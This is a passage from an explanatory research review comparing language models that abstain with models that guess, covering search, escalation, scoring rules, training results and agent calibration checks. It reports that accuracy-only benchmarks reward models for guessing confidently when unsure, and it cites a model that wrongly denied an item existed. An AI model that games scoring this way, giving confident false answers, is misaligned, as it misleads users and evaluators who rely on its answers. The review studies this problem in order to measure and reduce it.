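When search is optional, the abstaining version searches for every question it flags, while the guessing version searches for a random tenth of each kind of question. A search supplies the answer to 75% of unknown questions and never makes a right answer wrong. After a search, the abstaining version withholds half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. The larger model correctly answers all 500 familiar questions and half of the unknown ones, and it never abstains. A search costs 1 cent, and a call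 to the larger model costs 5 cents.

| Setting | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Abstaining | 458 | 92 | 450 | 0 | $0 |
| No tools | Guessing | 540 | 460 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Optional search | Abstaining | 719 | 172 | 109 | 450 | $4.50 |
| Optional search | Guessing | 566 | 434 | 0 | 100 | $1.00 |
| Forced search | Abstaining | 720 | 100 | 180 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
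| Forced search | Guessing | 800 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Escalation | Abstaining | 668 | 332 | 0 | 450 | $22.50 |
| Escalation | Guessing | 612 | 388 | 0 | 450 | $22.50 |

The guessing version gets more right answers with no tools and with forced search, and the abstaining version gets more in the other two settings. If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right answer does good, the abstaining version scores higher in every setting except forced search, where it gets 670 points to the guessing version's 700.

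A builder who can choose between forced and optional search should also compare across those settings. The guessing version with forced search scores 67 points more than the abstaining version with optional search and costs $5.50 more, so it is the better choice if a right answer is worth more than about 8 cents.

### What can spoil the comparison

The abstaining version may be more or less accurate than the guessing one even when neither can abstain, so researchers can make both answer every question and compare their accuracy. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) scores a model trained to abstain, both with abstention allowed and with an answer required. When it could abstain, the model did so on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of questions in GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, and it would have got most of these wrong. Comparing two unrelated commercial models doesn't isolate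 the effect of abstention, because they differ in many other ways. A stronger model isn't a substitute for the abstaining one either, since *AgentAbstain* found only a weak link between doing tasks well and stopping when they should.

The search tool can also hide any difference between the versions by answering almost every question. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly when it can search the web, and about 3% of the benchmark's own answers may be faulty. Guessing on the remaining questions could raise such a model's accuracy by at most 4.9 points. The test should therefore include questions on which the search sometimes fails.

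A prompt that encourages abstention may also discourage searching. The model then abstains on questions it could have answered by searching, as Mistral Small did in the audit of commercial products. Researchers can detect this by recording whether the model searched before each abstention.

Leaving unanswerable questions out of the test favours the guessing version. In the invented example with forced search, the guessing version gives 80 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones than the abstaining version, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 0.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Without the 100 unanswerable questions, it still gives 80 more right answers but only 50 more wrong ones, so the limit rises to 1.6.

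Some responses resemble abstentions but are no use as a trigger. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about items that the video game Minecraft added after the date of the available documents. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B replied that the game had no such item, so it would provide 0 points. The item exists and provides 4. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it separately from abstention. A harness would probably treat it as a confident answer and not start a search.

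The grading can also be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer may be missing from the list of accepted ones. This error probably hurts the guessing version more, because it answers more questions.

### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pair. Model A correctly signals when it is uncertain and never invents an answer. Model B is like A but always guesses when unsure. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so B is expected to outscore A however small p is.

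Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for such scores encourages guessing, and that adding a few specialised tests for false answers won't outweigh this incentive.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), so a guess has a positive expected score only when its probability of being right is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same relation to train models, with penalties of up to 20 points for wrong answers, which corresponds to a threshold of 95%.

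Kalai and colleagues say that their argument also covers models with search, because accuracy-only scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails to produce a confident answer. This is correct for the final response, but accuracy-only scoring penalises a model only for abstaining after the search, and rewards it for recognising its ignorance beforehand if this leads it to search. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer correctly and a 75% chance of being right after a search. It earns 0.1 points on average by guessing immediately and 0.75 by searching first.

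The abstaining model loses its advantage when the harness forces a search on every question. Both models then have the same documents, and the guessing model scores higher because it also answers the questions that the search didn't settle. Better search reduces this lead by leaving fewer such questions. Kalai and colleagues add that search may not help with some errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

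### One model trained to guess or to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the proposed test. It trained two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, by reinforcement learning on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. In one version, a right answer earned +1 and anything else, including an abstention, earned −1. In the other, an abstention earned 0 instead. It then tested the trained models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the averages over the four benchmarks, in per cent.

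| Model and setting | Guessing version, right | Guessing version, wrong | Abstaining version, right | Abstaining version, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 36.7 | 63.3 | 31.0 | 20.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 52.2 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 28.6 | 70.6 | 18.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 14.6 |

The guessing version gets more right answers in every row, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, and retrieval doesn't change that. But it also gives far more wrong answers. With documents, the guessing Llama's share of right answers is 7.8 points higher than the abstaining Llama's, and its share of wrong answers is 28.9 points higher. The abstaining Llama is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen, the threshold is 0.29.

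Without documents, the corresponding figures are 0.13 and 0.17. Documents thus weaken the case for abstaining, probably because they improve the guesses, but the abstaining version still does better unless errors do little harm. The comparison between settings is less certain if Wei and colleagues trained separate models for the two settings, but the comparisons within each row still hold.

The abstentions were also selective. With documents, the abstaining Llama got 15% fewer right answers than the guessing one and 61% fewer wrong ones. Wei and colleagues tried two other rewards for abstaining with the same model, documents and CRAG questions:

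| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (guessing version) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (abstaining version) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 cut wrong answers by 20.1 points and right answers by only 3.7. The last increase removed more right answers than wrong ones. Some readiness to abstain is clearly useful even when the model has documents, but training can easily produce too much.

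The two versions may not know equally much. The original Llama got 37.7% right with documents, and both versions improved on that after training. The guessing version may have learned more from its training as well as guessing more often, and measuring both versions' accuracy when they must answer would help separate these effects. The abstaining version gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original Llama, but that compares a model that had this training with one that didn't.

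*DeclineCraft* gives a less favourable result. It tests models with 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions on a Minecraft wiki as it stood in March 2025. Thakur and colleagues took three models that other researchers had trained to abstain and compared each with its base model. With one round of retrieval, Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-3B. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. All three trained models were on or near the best trade-off between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions that the other tested models had reached, so training made them more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

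### Abstention changes when the model can search

A model that often abstains without tools may not do so with them. Thakur and colleagues found that, across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models correctly abstained on an average of 17.1% of unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% with one round of it. However, the studies of sufficient context and over-searching found that documents made models less likely to abstain. The documents in the Minecraft test often list similar items, which may make the missing one easier to notice.

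When models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, however, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about a "Sulfur Cube" after one round, then retrieved a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from it.

The order of the models can also change, as Hermes3-3B's reversal in the over-searching study showed. A researcher who labels one model "abstaining" based on a test without tools may therefore compare the wrong pair once both models can search.

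### The same model with browsing on and off

Two commercial models, both now superseded, swap places in the results from *HalluHard*. The benchmark starts conversations from 950 questions on law, research, medicine and coding, and the models are asked to cite sources. For the first three subjects, the error rate is the share of checkable claims for which the cited source was wrong or did not support the claim. For coding, the judge looks for invented packages and functions.

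Fan and colleagues found that, without web search, GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower average error rate (53.8%) than Claude Opus 4.5 (60.0%). With search, Opus had the lower rate, at 30.2% compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. A test without search would therefore have picked the wrong model for a system with search. But these rates count errors among the claims a model makes and leave out the questions on which it abstains, so they don't show whether abstention helped.

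OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports separate rates for correct and wrong answers, but only with browsing off. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of questions correctly and 78.2% wrongly, which leaves about 5% for abstentions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 23.4% correctly and 75.0% wrongly. According to the card, browsing tends to reduce such errors. But with so few abstentions, these models would rarely trigger a search by abstaining, so they would depend on a harness that forces a search or on calling the tool unprompted.

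*WebGPT* (2021) reports that GPT-3, given a prompt designed to make it helpful, declined to comment on 49% of questions. A version that could browse the web almost always tried to answer, though it sometimes quoted unreliable sources. The browsing version also had extra training, so browsing may not be the only cause of the difference.

### How much of the test researchers have done

No study described so far tests a matched pair in all four settings. Wei and colleagues test small models in two of them, one without tools and one with retrieval on every question. Many studies cover only the setting without tools. The experiments in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, for example, use short factual answers without retrieval.

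*Honesty over Accuracy* studies escalation by training versions of a model with different penalties for errors and using them in a cascade. The Shopify study is closer to a working system, but its retraining changed more than how readily the sub-agent abstains.

The largest gap in the evidence is for optional search, where recognising ignorance should help most. MASH trains a model to search when it lacks an answer, but no experiment has compared such a model with an equally knowledgeable one that guesses, giving both the same search tool. The claim that an abstaining model makes better use of optional search therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on separate results for signals and triggers.

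### Testing confidence over a whole run

For agents, the test also has to establish whether the model's confidence is useful while a task is under way. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, propose a protocol for this. At each step, or checkpoint, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed. The researchers group the checkpoints from all runs by stated confidence and compare each group with the final outcomes:

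TC-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

TC-ECE stands for trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. Here n_b is the number of checkpoints in group b and n is the total number.

This single number can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent states 75% confidence at an early step in 100 runs, of which 90 succeed, and at a late step in another 100 runs, of which 60 succeed. The combined success rate is 75%, so the measured error is zero, although the agent was underconfident early and overconfident late. The protocol therefore adds several checks:

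- Report confidence minus success rate separately for each step, keeping the plus or minus sign.
- Report AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 or 0), alongside the calibration error.
- Compare the agent's confidence with a baseline that knows only how many steps have passed. The baseline must not use the final length of the run, which a live system can't know.
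- When estimating the margin of error, resample whole runs, because all the checkpoints in a run share one outcome.
- Switch off any rule that stops the agent when its confidence is low, since it would also determine which checkpoints the researchers see.

Lin and colleagues first applied the protocol to Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions, with a limit of six steps. The model's confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all steps together reduced the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the overconfidence at late steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (71.7% versus 65.7%) but was worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248.

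They also tested two small models on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. The table compares stated confidence and the step number as predictors of success.

| Task and model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The difference on HotpotQA is too small to be reliable. On ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so a step counter predicted failure much better than the agents' own confidence. Llama's confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibration brought its TC-ECE below 0.001, but it did so by making the confidence nearly constant, which left an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance.

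A guessing agent whose harness counts steps may therefore do as well as an agent that states its doubts, so a fair test on long tasks should include that kind of guessing agent. Better prediction doesn't guarantee better results, because help may come too late. Lin and colleagues argue that when a signal controls what the agent does, researchers must measure whether those decisions improve outcomes.

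In ALFWorld runs with an error, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models' average confidence in the action at that step was about 85%. The agents got back to where they had been before the error in about 60% of these runs, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because recovering had used up too many of the 50 steps. A test on long tasks should therefore record when each version first asks for help as well as how often it asks.
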